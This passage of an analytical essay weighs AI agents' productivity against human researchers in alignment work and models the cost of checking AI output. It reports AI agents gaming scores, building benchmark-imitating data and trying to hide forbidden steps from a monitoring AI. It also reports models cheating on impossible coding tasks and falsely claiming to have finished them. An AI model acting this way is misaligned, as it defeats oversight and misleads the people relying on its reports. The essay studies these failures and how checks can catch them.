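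The study covered ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours devising training methods for a small open model. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

The human participants were 28 researchers who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. They submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures, and had up to eight hours for each idea. Chen and colleagues paid them $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees.

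The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. The human ideas were easy to beat on three of the seven, where none both scored above zero and passed the check on the model's general abilities. On the other four, the agents needed 8.6 hours on average.

These figures allow a rough estimate of output per hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours used 32 AI-hours and cost about $130 in model fees. People submitted about four ideas per failure and spent up to eight hours on each, so the best human idea took up to 34 hours and $5,100 to find. By this estimate, an AI-hour and a human hour achieve about the same amount, and the agents' advantage is that their hours cost much less, though the estimate excludes the cost of GPUs.

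The estimate is biased towards the agents because the people could not iterate. Researchers submitted written proposals and never saw them run, while the agents ran a method, checked its score, revised it and ran it again, about 150 times for each failure. The best human proposal on deception described its settings as "starting values to tune", but its author had no chance to tune them. The agents' best method for the same failure used the same core idea of training the model to give the same answer with and without pressure. Their version closed 82% of the gap after a long search, but nobody knows how much the researcher's version would have closed after a week of revision.

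Picking the best of 150 scores adds a second bias. Suppose all the methods were equally good and random error moved each score by about 3 points (one standard deviation). The highest of 150 scores would be about 8 points too high on average, while the highest of four would be about 3 points too high. The agents would then appear to lead by 5 points without having found anything better.

Some of the agents' lead is real, since trying 150 methods is a good way to find one that works. Their top method also beat the untrained model for all ten failures on a benchmark the agents had never seen. But that test compares the agents' methods only with the untrained model, and the comparison with people uses the scores that the agents were trying to raise.

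The methods also made the models worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The methods still passed the check on general abilities because it could only detect drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

Chen and colleagues' AI monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent re-ran an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, deliberately exploiting the best-of-150 bias. Ten agents built training data that imitated the benchmark's format, and eight tried to hide a forbidden step from the AI that reviewed their plans. Some did more than one of these. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three for its failure. The agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so one that tried harder might be more difficult to catch and do more damage.

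In a final experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. They scored the results with Petri, a tool in which one AI tries to provoke another into bad behaviour. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set had about 2,400 examples, and the model trained on it scored 65%. The released Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, scores 72%.

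This is close to what the plan for automated alignment requires, which is for each model to help align a better one. But Sonnet 5 was optimising the audit score itself, and only for ten failures, whereas Anthropic's full training has to deal with many others. We also can't compare the result with human performance, because nobody gave a researcher the same early model and 60 hours.

### Telling the agents where to start

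People often claim the choice of research direction for themselves, and the two experiments seem to disagree about what it is worth.

In April, Wen and colleagues gave each of the nine agents a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as looking inside the model with interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. A second team of nine got no hints, and its agents soon settled on a few similar ideas. The team with hints scored 0.97, while the team without them scored almost three times the people's 0.23. The nine short hints therefore raised the score by roughly 0.3. They can't have taken long to write, so writing them may have been the most productive hour of human work in either experiment.

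In August, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well. On jailbreaks, they also compared teams given no human idea, one shared idea or five different ones, running each arrangement seven times. The teams with no human idea finished highest, but their lead was within the margin of error. Starting with five different ideas made the search more varied at first, but the difference disappeared after about 20 methods.

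The April agents got a vague direction and worked out the rest, while the August agents got a complete proposal with instructions to build it first. Wen and colleagues had also tried giving agents specific ideas that Claude had written in advance, and found that this worked much worse than giving them vague directions.

The August agents also needed human ideas less, because four other agents had already surveyed the literature for them. Chen and colleagues say their comparison can therefore show only whether it helps to have a person set the direction, not whether human ideas help. When they removed the survey from a run on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though they did this only once.

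Variety may also matter less when a good method is already known. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used the same basic technique, and the scores kept rising. Weak-to-strong supervision had no such established method. The August agents also ran on a newer model, which may have needed less help.

The August result is based on many more runs than the April one, which compared a single team of each kind, but the two are compatible. A team working on an open problem should probably still spend an hour writing varied hints, since they take very little effort. Spending eight hours on a full proposal for a well-known failure looks like a poor use of a researcher's day.

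### Decisions without a score

Agents in both experiments had a number to raise. Much less evidence exists on research decisions that come without one.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test based on sessions from early 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed various models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's next step was better than the researcher's. Anthropic's best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

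Choosing moments when people went wrong obviously favours the AI. Anthropic therefore repeated the test on 127 moments at which the researcher's choice had been strong, and there the models won only about 20% of the time. If a share $q$ of a researcher's decisions are weak ones, the two results together suggest that AI would choose better in this share of all cases:

$$0.64q + 0.20(1-q)$$

This exceeds one half only if $q$ is above 0.68, so on these figures researchers would make the better choice most of the time unless more than two-thirds of their decisions were poor. The calculation assumes that Claude is a fair judge of Claude and that the 20% applies to the newest model.

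Anthropic also tests how much faster each new model can make a piece of training code run. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast, while Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast on average. Across the two tests, AI is far ahead of people at speeding up code and roughly level with them, or behind, at choosing the next step. This supports Anthropic's view that research taste and judgement are an area of human comparative advantage "for now". But choosing the next step in a debugging session is a much smaller decision than choosing a research agenda.

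Leike writes in *Alignment is not solved* that Claude has passed the research brainstorming interview that Anthropic's alignment team gives to job candidates since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in early 2025. People and AI rarely take the same test of fuzzy work, but a pass doesn't show how Claude compares with the candidates who were hired. Brainstorming is also the part of formalization for which Africa already thought AI was useful. He thought people were needed to pick the right idea from the list.

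Si, Chu and colleagues (November 2026) tested research decisions on a larger scale in *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* They took 152 papers chosen for talks at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. For each paper, they gave an AI agent three separate tasks: to propose an idea from the earlier papers that paper drew on, to design experiments for the real idea, and to write up the real results. They scored the agent against a checklist made from the original paper, giving one point for each matching item and half a point for each partial match.

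The agents scored 0.65 out of 1 for writing, 0.36 for designing experiments and 0.29 for the best of their ideas. Their ideas averaged 0.15. They did worst at proposing ideas for papers on benchmarks and evaluation, scoring 0.18, compared with 0.49 for papers that analyse existing systems.

These numbers measure how closely an agent's work resembles the original paper, not how productive the agent is, although AI does score lowest where Africa expected it to be weakest. An agent that proposed a better idea than the one in the paper would score close to zero. A second human team given the same earlier papers would also choose a different project, and a score of 0.29 means little without knowing how different that project would be. Si and colleagues also used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an old model by November, because a newer one might have been trained on the papers.

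One of their findings avoids the problem of resemblance. In a random sample of 20 cases, they judged that 17 of the AI's ideas mainly combined elements of the papers it had been given, while none of the human ideas did. A combination can still be a good idea. The human ideas were also among the best at the conference that year, so an average researcher might well combine more often.

### Running time, tokens and lines of code

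Companies have published far more about how much they use AI than about how much it achieves. By mid-August 2026, agents at OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. Before June, the agents' total was lower than the people's. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described this as "more than three days of research output" for each human day. But OpenAI measured how long the agents ran, so an agent that retries a broken job all night adds as much to the total as one that spends the night fixing it.

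Spending has the same weakness. OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, which is more than half the cost of a day's work at $150 an hour. The help could be worth more or less than its price.

OpenAI came closer to measuring output when it used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had done what researchers asked. It grouped tasks by how long they would take a person, and success rates generally rose across the groups between January and July. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still involved at least one human intervention, and those successes can't be credited entirely to the AI. The analysis also leaves out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which probably removes much of the fuzziest work.

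OpenAI sorted the tokens the agents produced (the word fragments that models read and write) into six phases of research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Token use grew in every phase between January and August, but high-level planning was still only "a minimal fraction" of the total.

Planning may make up a small share of AI usage even if AI is good at it. A plan may take one paragraph and the code to carry it out thousands of lines, so planning would be a tiny fraction of the tokens even if agents did all of it. Researchers may also keep the decisions for themselves because they enjoy making them or are responsible for the result.

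A more basic problem is that the shares depend on how the team has divided the work. In the invented five-task project, AI is better than people at choosing the question, but with 10 or 100 AI-hours it shouldn't do any of that task, so none of that team's tokens would go to planning. A team therefore can't use its division of labour as evidence of whether that division is right.

The same caution applies to Leike's account of how much of Anthropic's research work Claude now does. His poll of alignment managers is more informative. A manager who would give up 10% of the staff to keep the AI tools must think that the other 90% can do as much with the tools as everyone could without them, which would require the tools to raise each person's output by at least 11%. For a manager who would give up 25%, the figure is 33%.

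Anthropic's staff gave a much higher estimate a few months later, in March 2026. The median estimate among 130 people on its research teams was that they produced four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. At that rate, a manager should be willing to lose three-quarters of the staff to keep the AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower than four, and Mythos Preview was a better model than the managers had. The two groups may also have had different work in mind. If AI makes half of a job ten times as fast and doesn't speed up the other half, the whole job gets only 1.8 times as fast. Both figures describe people working with AI, so neither measures the output of AI alone.

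Individual successes are another poor guide. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, warns that it is hard to judge the size of AI's contributions relative to human effort, and that people tend to report the successes. For example, Anthropic describes an engineer who asked Claude to find out why tens of thousands of training jobs were crashing. Claude took about two hours to do what would normally take a person two to three days. That gives a ratio of about 0.1, but Anthropic chose the case, and the human time was estimated rather than measured.

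### The empty cells

The table below sorts these results into Africa's categories and splits open-ended work by whether it has a score. A dash means none of the studies above provides a usable figure. The AI entry in the first row comes from a benchmark that Anthropic cites, in which an AI has to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data.

| Kind of work | People | AI | People's output per hour relative to AI's |
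|---|---|---|---|
| Specified execution | – | Reproduces nearly all the results in a benchmark of published papers | – |
| Open-ended work with a score | Code 4 times as fast in 4–8 hours; best of about four training ideas in up to 34 hours | Code 52 times as fast; a better training method in about 32 AI-hours | Very roughly 1 for training methods; probably much lower for speeding up code |
| Open-ended work without a score | – | Better next step than the researcher's in 64% of weak moments and about 20% of strong ones | – |
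| Making vague concerns precise | – | – | – |
| Strategic judgement | – | – | – |

Africa's categories are too broad for a team to assign a whole category at once. The only row with ratios has two very different ones. Finding a training method and speeding up code both count as open-ended work with a score, but AI's lead seems far greater in one than in the other.

The missing figure in the first row matters little, because AI can clearly run a standard benchmark more cheaply than a researcher can, and any plausible figure would lead to the same decision. For the last two rows, a team has only Africa's judgement and a little evidence from related tasks.

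His advice could still be right, because the rule depends on the order of the ratios more than on their exact size. If AI is ten times as productive as people at execution, people should give up execution before formalization as long as AI is less than ten times as productive at formalization. AI could be much better than Africa thinks without changing his team's comparative advantage. But the team can't use his forecasts to decide whether to give up formalization or strategic judgement first. A lab can't use them to decide whether to hire either, because that depends on how close AI's output on these tasks is to zero.

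Formalization is probably the easier of the two to test. An experimenter could give several researchers and several AI agents the same vague concern to define, with equal time and the same chance to revise. Other people, who don't know who wrote what, could then turn each definition into a test and try it on models trained deliberately to misbehave in the relevant way. Counting the definitions that catch these models would be safer than asking experts which ones they like, since Bowkis and colleagues expect AI to produce convincing work with errors that reviewers miss.

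Strategic judgement is harder to test, because it may take years to find out whether a research agenda was a good choice. By then the AI in the trial will be long out of date.

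## Adding the cost of checking AI work

So far, every AI judgement has counted as a finding as soon as the AI produced it. In practice, a person has to check it first, and the time this takes can limit a team more than the speed of its AI does.

In the two-task example, the team had ten human hours and 1,000 AI-hours. Without any checking, it produced 1,827 findings, and each hour a person spent judging added 0.9 of a finding. Now suppose nobody can rely on an AI's judgement until a person has spent six minutes checking it. Ten human hours are enough for 100 checks, so the team gets 100 findings. Producing them takes 55 AI-hours, and the team has no use for the other 945.

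A human hour is now worth ten findings instead of 0.9. People should spend all their time checking, because an hour of judging from scratch would yield only one finding. An extra $150 of AI time used to add 68 findings but now adds none, while another hour of checking adds ten findings and needs $22 of AI time. If the findings are worth that cost, the lab should keep hiring until it has about 182 human hours, enough to check everything that 1,000 AI-hours can produce.

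The result depends heavily on how long a check takes.

| Time to check one judgement | Findings | AI-hours used | Findings per human hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 1,800 | 990 | 180 |
| 1 minute | 600 | 330 | 60 |
| 6 minutes | 100 | 55 | 10 |
| 30 minutes | 20 | 11 | 2 |
| 54 minutes | 11 | 6 | 1.1 |
| 60 minutes | 10 | 5.5 | 1 |

When a check takes an hour, people might as well judge the experiments themselves. They still gain from having AI run the experiments, since on their own they would produce only five findings. If a check takes longer than an hour, they should ignore the AI's judgements. Human time limits the output unless a check takes less than about 20 seconds. Between 20 seconds and an hour, halving the checking time would double the output, but an AI that judged twice as fast would not increase it.

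Mistakes add to checking time, because a person who rejects one answer has to check another. If a check takes $c$ hours and a share $q$ of the AI's attempts are right, each accepted answer takes an average of $c/q$ hours of human time. With six-minute checks and an AI that is right 80% of the time, each accepted answer takes 7.5 minutes, and the team produces 80 findings. If the AI were right only 10% of the time, each accepted answer would take an hour of checking, and using the AI would save no time.

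### How much checking to pay for

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theory of the whole economy around this bottleneck. They compare two costs for every task. The cost to automate falls as computing power and knowledge grow. The cost to verify is

$$c_H = w(S) \cdot \frac{t_{fb}}{S}$$

where $t_{fb}$ is the time it takes for the true outcome to become clear, $S$ is the checker's experience and $w(S)$ is the checker's wage. An employer can safely hand a task to AI if automating it costs less than human labour and verifying it costs less than the employer's budget for checking.

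Catalini and colleagues call the tasks that meet both conditions the Safe Industrial Zone. Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify make up the Runaway Risk Zone, where employers are tempted to use AI without checking its work. People keep the tasks that they can verify but AI cannot yet do cheaply. The remaining tasks meet neither condition.

In the example, an AI judgement costs $2 and a six-minute check costs $15, so the judgement is in the safe zone if the checking budget is more than $15. An overall safety assessment is much harder to place there. Catalini and colleagues treat work as expensive to check when its outcome is slow to appear, even if reading it takes only minutes, because the checker is responsible for any error until it comes to light. An error in assessing a dangerous AI system could come to light after the system's release, when the check is no longer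 useful.

More experienced checkers do not necessarily make checking cheaper. If pay rises faster than experience $S$, say as $S^{1.5}$, doubling a checker's experience halves the time per check but multiplies the wage by 2.8, so each check costs 41% more. Catalini and colleagues assume this pay pattern without measuring it. Even if they are right, a team that is short of human hours may want the more expensive checker. In the example, someone who took three minutes per check instead of six would add ten findings an hour for about $300 in extra pay and AI time.

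A lab can budget for checking and still not get it, because the person doing the work has their own reasons to stop early. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to AI unchecked, or give it to AI and check the result. If the worker gives it to AI, the chance of success is

$$p_a + (1-p_a)\,\phi(s)\,p_w$$

Here $p_a$ is the AI's success rate, $p_w$ is the worker's, and $\phi(s)$ is the chance that checking effort $s$ catches an AI error, which the worker then corrects by redoing the task. The worker keeps checking until the burden of a little more effort would outweigh its benefit to them.

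A slight improvement in the AI can abruptly change the behaviour of a worker who cannot spot its errors. In the model's main illustration, success is worth 14 units more to the worker than failure, and the worker succeeds 75% of the time by hand. Suppose that doing the task by hand takes 1.2 units of effort. If the AI succeeds 65% of the time, using it would save that effort but lose 1.4 units of expected benefit, so the worker does the task by hand. If the AI improves to 67%, the expected loss falls to 1.12 units, and the worker hands over everything unchecked. The success rate therefore drops from 75% to 67% because the AI improved. The employer, for whom success is worth 26 units more than failure, loses about 2.1 units of expected benefit and values the saved effort at only 0.4 units.

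Huang and colleagues also fitted the model to one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician alone matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 17 cases, the AI alone did so in 14 cases, and the clinician with the AI's help did so in 15. Under the model's assumptions, checking took 62% as long as reading the X-rays from scratch but caught only 9% of the AI's errors. Because the results differ by only one to three cases, the exercise illustrates how to use the model but doesn't test it, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that an employer who can observe checking could reward it directly, which leads more workers to check in the model.

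The right amount of checking also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, add a price on risk to the cost of each worker. Moving a task from a person to an AI lowers the total cost if and only if

$$C_{AI} + \lambda R_{AI} < C_{H} + \lambda R_{H}$$

where $C$ is the ordinary cost, $R$ is the risk and $\lambda$ converts risk into money. AI can therefore be far cheaper to run and still be the wrong choice.

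Suppose an unchecked AI judgement costs $2 and is wrong 10% of the time, a checked one costs $17 and is wrong 6% of the time, and a person's own judgement costs $150 and is wrong 5% of the time. The team should use AI unchecked when the cost of a wrong judgement, $\lambda$, is below $375, check the AI's work when $\lambda$ is between $375 and $13,300, and have a person do the judging when it is higher. A mistake that led a company to release a dangerous system could cost billions, so in that case even a tiny difference in error rates would outweigh the money saved on judging.

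But Banerjee and colleagues take both risks as given. Nobody knows how often AI makes mistakes in alignment research that get past a human check.

### One check for several steps

Teams can also save human time by having AI do several steps in a row and checking only the last. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* works out when this pays. Let $t^M_i$ be the time a person needs to do step $i$ by hand, $t^A_i$ the time they need to prompt the AI and check one attempt, and $q_i$ the chance that the attempt succeeds. If the person has the AI retry until it succeeds, a chain from step $\ell$ to step $r$ takes

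$$\frac{t^A_r}{q_\ell \times q_{\ell+1} \times \dots \times q_r}$$

hours of human time. Every step's success rate affects the cost, but only the last step's checking time does.

Suppose an AI writes test scenarios, labels a model's answers as honest or dishonest, and then analyses the labels. It succeeds at these steps 90%, 80% and 90% of the time, and each check takes an hour. A person could do the labelling in one hour. Having the AI do it would take an average of $1/0.8 = 1.25$ hours of checking, so a manager who looked only at this step would give it to the person.

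With a person doing the middle step, the project takes

$$\frac{1}{0.9} + 1 + \frac{1}{0.9} = 3.22 \text{ hours}$$

of human time. If AI does all three steps and the person checks only the analysis, it takes

$$\frac{1}{0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.9} = 1.54 \text{ hours.}$$

(This assumes that the first and last steps would each take a person more than 1.11 hours by hand. Otherwise the person should do those too.)

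The person is better at labelling, but if they take over that step from the AI, somebody also has to check the scenarios separately. AI's success rate on labelling could fall to 38% before it made sense to bring the person back. In the paper's more extreme example, AI succeeds at the middle step only 30% of the time, and a person can do that step in about half the human time that using AI for it alone would take. Having AI do the full chain still takes only 15.6 units of human time, compared with 35.4 if each step goes to whichever side is better at it.

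This overturns comparative advantage only as a rule for assigning one step at a time. The manager should still decide by opportunity cost, but has to compare whole arrangements of the work. In another of the paper's examples, a project has two steps that suit AI and two that do not. If the two kinds alternate, people should do all four steps, at a cost of 28 units. If the two that suit AI come one after the other, a single check covers both and the cost falls to about 24. A team may therefore save time by reordering its work, even if its AI does not improve.

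Data on how people use AI at work fit the theory. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* reports that the steps AI does tend to be next to each other, and that AI is more likely to do a given step in workflows where it also does the steps on either side. But these data cannot show whether the final checks catch the errors.

### What a final check can miss

The saving of 1.68 hours depends on a one-hour check of the analysis being enough to reveal a mistake in the scenarios or the labels. The paper allows for checks that take longer as a chain grows, and says that chaining can still save time if the extra checking time is small enough. In the three-step example, chaining stops saving time once the final check takes more than 2.09 hours. If the checker had to spend an hour on each step to be sure of the result, the chain would take 4.63 hours, and the person should go back to doing the labelling.

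A quick check that misses errors is worse than a slow one, because a count of hours worked leaves out the harm from those errors. The table below gives the human time for both arrangements and the share of accepted results that are wrong. It assumes the person never mislabels anything.

| Share of failed attempts that a check catches | Chain: hours | Chain: wrong results | Person labels: hours | Person labels: wrong results |
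|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.54 | 0% | 3.22 | 0% |
| 90% | 1.46 | 5% | 3.20 | 2% |
| 50% | 1.21 | 21% | 3.11 | 10% |

The chain appears to get cheaper as checking gets worse, because the checker sends fewer attempts back. If checks catch half of all failures, the chain saves 1.89 hours, worth $284 at $150 an hour, but makes a wrong result about 11 percentage points more likely. That is worthwhile only if a wrong result costs less than about $2,550. The chain probably does worse than this in practice, because a mislabelled answer is easier to spot among the labels than in a finished analysis.

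Bowkis and colleagues expect human checks to miss many of AI's mistakes. They give five reasons why these mistakes may be harder to find than those human researchers make.

The most important factor is optimisation pressure. Developers train AI partly on human approval, which removes only the mistakes people notice. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes, reviewers would catch 80 of them, and training eliminates those 80. The reviewers' catch rate falls from 80% to zero, but the agent's work is no worse, because reviewers would have missed the other 20 anyway. However, reviewers who find no mistakes may conclude that there are none, and Bowkis and colleagues think further training could make the remaining mistakes even harder to see.

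AI may also make mistakes that no person would. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to the model being tested. Anyone who noticed could fix this in seconds, but a reviewer might not think to look. Models can sometimes tell who wrote a text from much subtler clues, so details that no reviewer would check could also reveal a test.

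Two more reasons concern quantity. Agents can produce far more research than people, so reviewers may have to hurry, and a safety assessment may rest on more papers than anyone can keep track of. These papers are also likely to be more alike than human ones, because copies of one model share weights and training data. Bowkis and colleagues' final reason is that the case for trusting a superintelligent system may involve ideas that people cannot follow, however long they spend checking.

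The evidence for these reasons is uneven. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests from spring 2026. In these tests, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such a task in 29% of samples. Because developers caught these cases, the tests are poor evidence about errors that escape detection. The scoring tricks that Wen and colleagues failed to predict are better evidence that AI goes wrong in unfamiliar ways. The argument about superintelligent systems is still speculation.

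### Ten correct papers and a wrong conclusion

Even if every paper is sound, people can make mistakes when they combine them. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all rest on one theory of how agents behave. Adding invented numbers to that example illustrates how large the error can be.

Suppose that, before any tests, there is a 50% chance that the agent is scheming. Each of the ten papers reports a different test that the agent passed. If the theory is right, a scheming agent is half as likely to pass each test as one that isn't scheming. If the theory is wrong, both are equally likely to pass. Every paper correctly gives a 10% chance that the theory is wrong.

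Taken alone, each paper makes a pass $0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.55$ times as likely from a scheming agent as from one that isn't scheming. A reviewer who treats the papers as independent multiplies the ten results:

$$0.55^{10} \approx 0.0025$$

Starting from even odds, this gives a 0.25% chance that the agent is scheming. But the theory is either right for all ten papers or wrong for all ten, so the correct calculation is

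$$0.9 \times 0.5^{10} + 0.1 \times 1 \approx 0.101$$

This gives a chance of 9.2%, which is 36 times as high. Another 90 papers based on the same theory would lower it only to 9.1%.

Someone has to work out what the papers have in common, which the six-minute checks don't cover. Bowkis and colleagues trace the correlations between papers to shared features of the agents, shared biases among human reviewers, and shared methods and assumptions in the research. Some links are obvious, as when two papers use the same technique to look inside a model. Others may appear only in a larger group of papers, no two of which are correlated. The links can also change suddenly. For example, if the next agent learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't fails at once.

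A reviewer who suspects a shared flaw could avoid overconfidence by refusing to go below 9% until somebody tests the theory itself. But then the AI-hours spent on the 90 extra papers are wasted, because those papers hardly changed the estimate.

### Making the checks better

Bowkis and colleagues think agents will have to become reliable at tasks people judge badly, and they consider two ways to train them. One is generalisation, in which developers train an agent on tasks people can check and hope the skill carries over. For example, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests and so become good at designing new ones. But to find out whether the skill had carried over, people would have to judge the new tests, which they can't do reliably.

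With scalable oversight, developers break a hard judgement into easier ones. In a debate, for instance, two AIs argue for opposite answers, and a person judges the single point that decides the dispute. This helps if that point is easier to judge than the original question. Some points will still be hard to judge, such as how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a large one. Existing methods also can't combine the answers well when their uncertainties are correlated.

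Safety engineers already use Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams of how claims depend on one another, with probabilities attached. A network that included the shared theory would give the correct 9.2% in the ten-paper example, but somebody would have to know about the theory to include it.

Bowkis and colleagues also propose "compactification", in which an agent replaces a large body of research with a few new results. Developers would score the new results by how well a second agent could use them to predict the original conclusions. Reviewers would have less to read and fewer correlations to track. But the score depends on agreement with the original research, so an error that runs through all of that research could carry over into the new results.

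A more immediately useful proposal is to measure what share of errors reviewers miss. One team would have an agent hide errors in a set of papers, and another team would try to find them with AI's help. This would supply the catch rate used in the three-step calculation, at least for planted errors. Unintentional errors could be harder to find, particularly if training has already removed the obvious ones.

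Having AI do the checking would relieve the shortage of human hours, but Catalini and colleagues warn that it can create false confidence. If the checking AI has the same blind spots as the AI that did the work, a lab can check more of its research while the same errors keep getting through. That is one reason an independent human reviewer might be worth more than their speed suggests.

### Checking by experiment

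Chen and colleagues reply directly to Bowkis and colleagues that nobody has to find an error by reading if an experiment will expose it. Chen's team judged their agents' methods by benchmarks fixed in advance, so how convincing a method sounded did not affect the result.

The agents produced far more methods than people could have checked by rerunning them. Before training a model, an agent had to write a short paper explaining its method, and it could not change the paper after seeing the result. An AI monitor compared the paper with the code, and a separate program scored the trained model. Chen and colleagues then tried the leading methods on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the improvements persisted. The methods also reduced bad behaviour in almost all the Petri audits, which lasted one to five conversation turns.

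Checks like these take very little human time per method, so a team doing this kind of work could be near the top of the first table, with AI-hours again the main limit. Carlsmith is optimistic about the parts of alignment research that resemble normal science, because people have a good record of evaluating normal science.

Experiments can still mislead if they test the wrong thing. When Chen and colleagues had agents optimise for a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. Someone who saw only that benchmark would have accepted a method that didn't work, and rerunning the benchmark would have produced the same misleading score.

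The most direct test of alignment is also unsafe to run. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, describes a trade-off between how direct a test is and how safe it is. Developers of a trading AI can start with virtual money, then move to real money and learn from losses they can afford, but releasing a superintelligent system to see whether it is aligned might leave no chance to try again.

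According to the note, people still disagree about how far results from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones, and the answer depends partly on whether AI improves smoothly or in jumps. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, a method that worked on one will probably work on the next. After a large jump, a method that passed every available test could still fail. An AI can offer an opinion on which case applies, but checking that opinion may take a person as long as working out the answer themselves.

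## Deciding which tasks people should keep regardless

Suppose AI becomes better than people at every part of alignment research, including checking it, and computing power is so cheap that AI time always costs less than the human time it replaces. A lab could still use comparative advantage to decide what work to give the people it has, but comparative advantage would not justify continuing to pay them.

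The lab might have other reasons to keep a task with people. People may have a right to make certain decisions, their mistakes may differ from an AI's, an AI may be a poor judge of its own successor, and people who stop doing research may lose the ability to check it. A better model would weaken only some of these reasons.

### Knowing what people want

In May 2026 Noah Smith extended his argument about jobs to alignment. He wrote that people will always have a comparative advantage in knowing what they want, and so will always have work keeping AI on task. His example is Bill Lumbergh, the boss in the film *Office Space*, who can't do his engineers' jobs but keeps them more or less working for the company. Smith thinks that checking AI and aligning it will become the same job, because as AI makes fewer factual mistakes, the main thing left to check will be whether its work is what somebody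 wanted.

People may not always have a comparative advantage in knowing what they want, because that depends on how far ahead AI is at everything else. Suppose an AI could predict what a lab's leaders would choose after a month of discussion, and was right 95% of the time, while the leaders' own first guesses were right 80% of the time. The leaders might still have a comparative advantage in knowing what they want, if AI's lead was larger on other tasks. But because AI time is so cheap, the lab would get better answers for less money by asking the AI.

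Smith grants that people may be bad at knowing what will make them happy, and that an AI might one day know them better than they know themselves. He replies that such an AI would probably have its own goals. That is a good reason to distrust its answers, but it doesn't depend on comparative advantage.

A better defence of Smith's conclusion is that predicting a choice is different from making it. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, compare choosing research questions to holding an election. Even if an AI could predict the result with certainty, announcing the winner would not replace the vote, because the winner's authority comes from citizens deliberating and voting. Heidari and Mohseni also think people form their values partly by arguing about them, so there may be no fixed answer to predict beforehand. They assume throughout that AI is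 more accurate, less biased and more efficient than human scientists, so better models would not weaken their case.

The assignment rule can reserve a task for people regardless of AI's ability, but only trivially. If the task is to have the public choose, AI's output is zero however capable it is, so people have both an absolute and a comparative advantage by definition. AI could do the task, and might do it better, if it were defined instead as finding out what the public would choose. We can't tell which definition is right by measuring productivity.

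The economist Daniel Susskind distinguishes economic limits to automation, which come from comparative advantage, from preference limits and moral limits. A preference limit exists where people prefer that a human do something, such as play chess, which remains popular although a computer beat the world champion in 1997. A moral limit exists where people think a human *ought* to do something, such as pass sentence on a criminal.

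Susskind thinks each kind of limit has a weakness. Economic limits may leave people with work that pays too little to live on, and tastes can change. A moral limit will last only if it doesn't depend on results. For example, people who want human judges because they explain their decisions better will have to reconsider once AI explains its decisions better. This wouldn't affect the reasoning of someone who thinks that only a person may judge another person, though Susskind expects very good AI to test that conviction.

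There seems to be a lasting moral limit on letting AI decide what AI should be for, or whether to release a powerful system or pause its development. These decisions affect many people who never agreed to let an AI make them, though most of those people never agreed to let a company's executives make them either. Heidari and Mohseni give authority over the goals and uses of research to human institutions and the communities it affects, and authority over methods and interpretation to researchers. On that view, approval from a person at the lab isn't enough to release a system, because the public needs some say too.

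The argument also doesn't cover every decision. Heidari and Mohseni would let AI make many routine choices, because full deliberation takes a lot of time and effort, and even legislatures save it for important matters. They don't object to AI proposing research agendas or working out what the public wants.

### The November 2026 dispute

AI companies argued publicly about this in November 2026. In the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees had come to think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Her sources were people familiar with the company's internal discussions.

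Mills also collected remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO. In February he said that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. In 2024 he suggested that AI systems might one day lead research groups and give orders to the humans in them. But he also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

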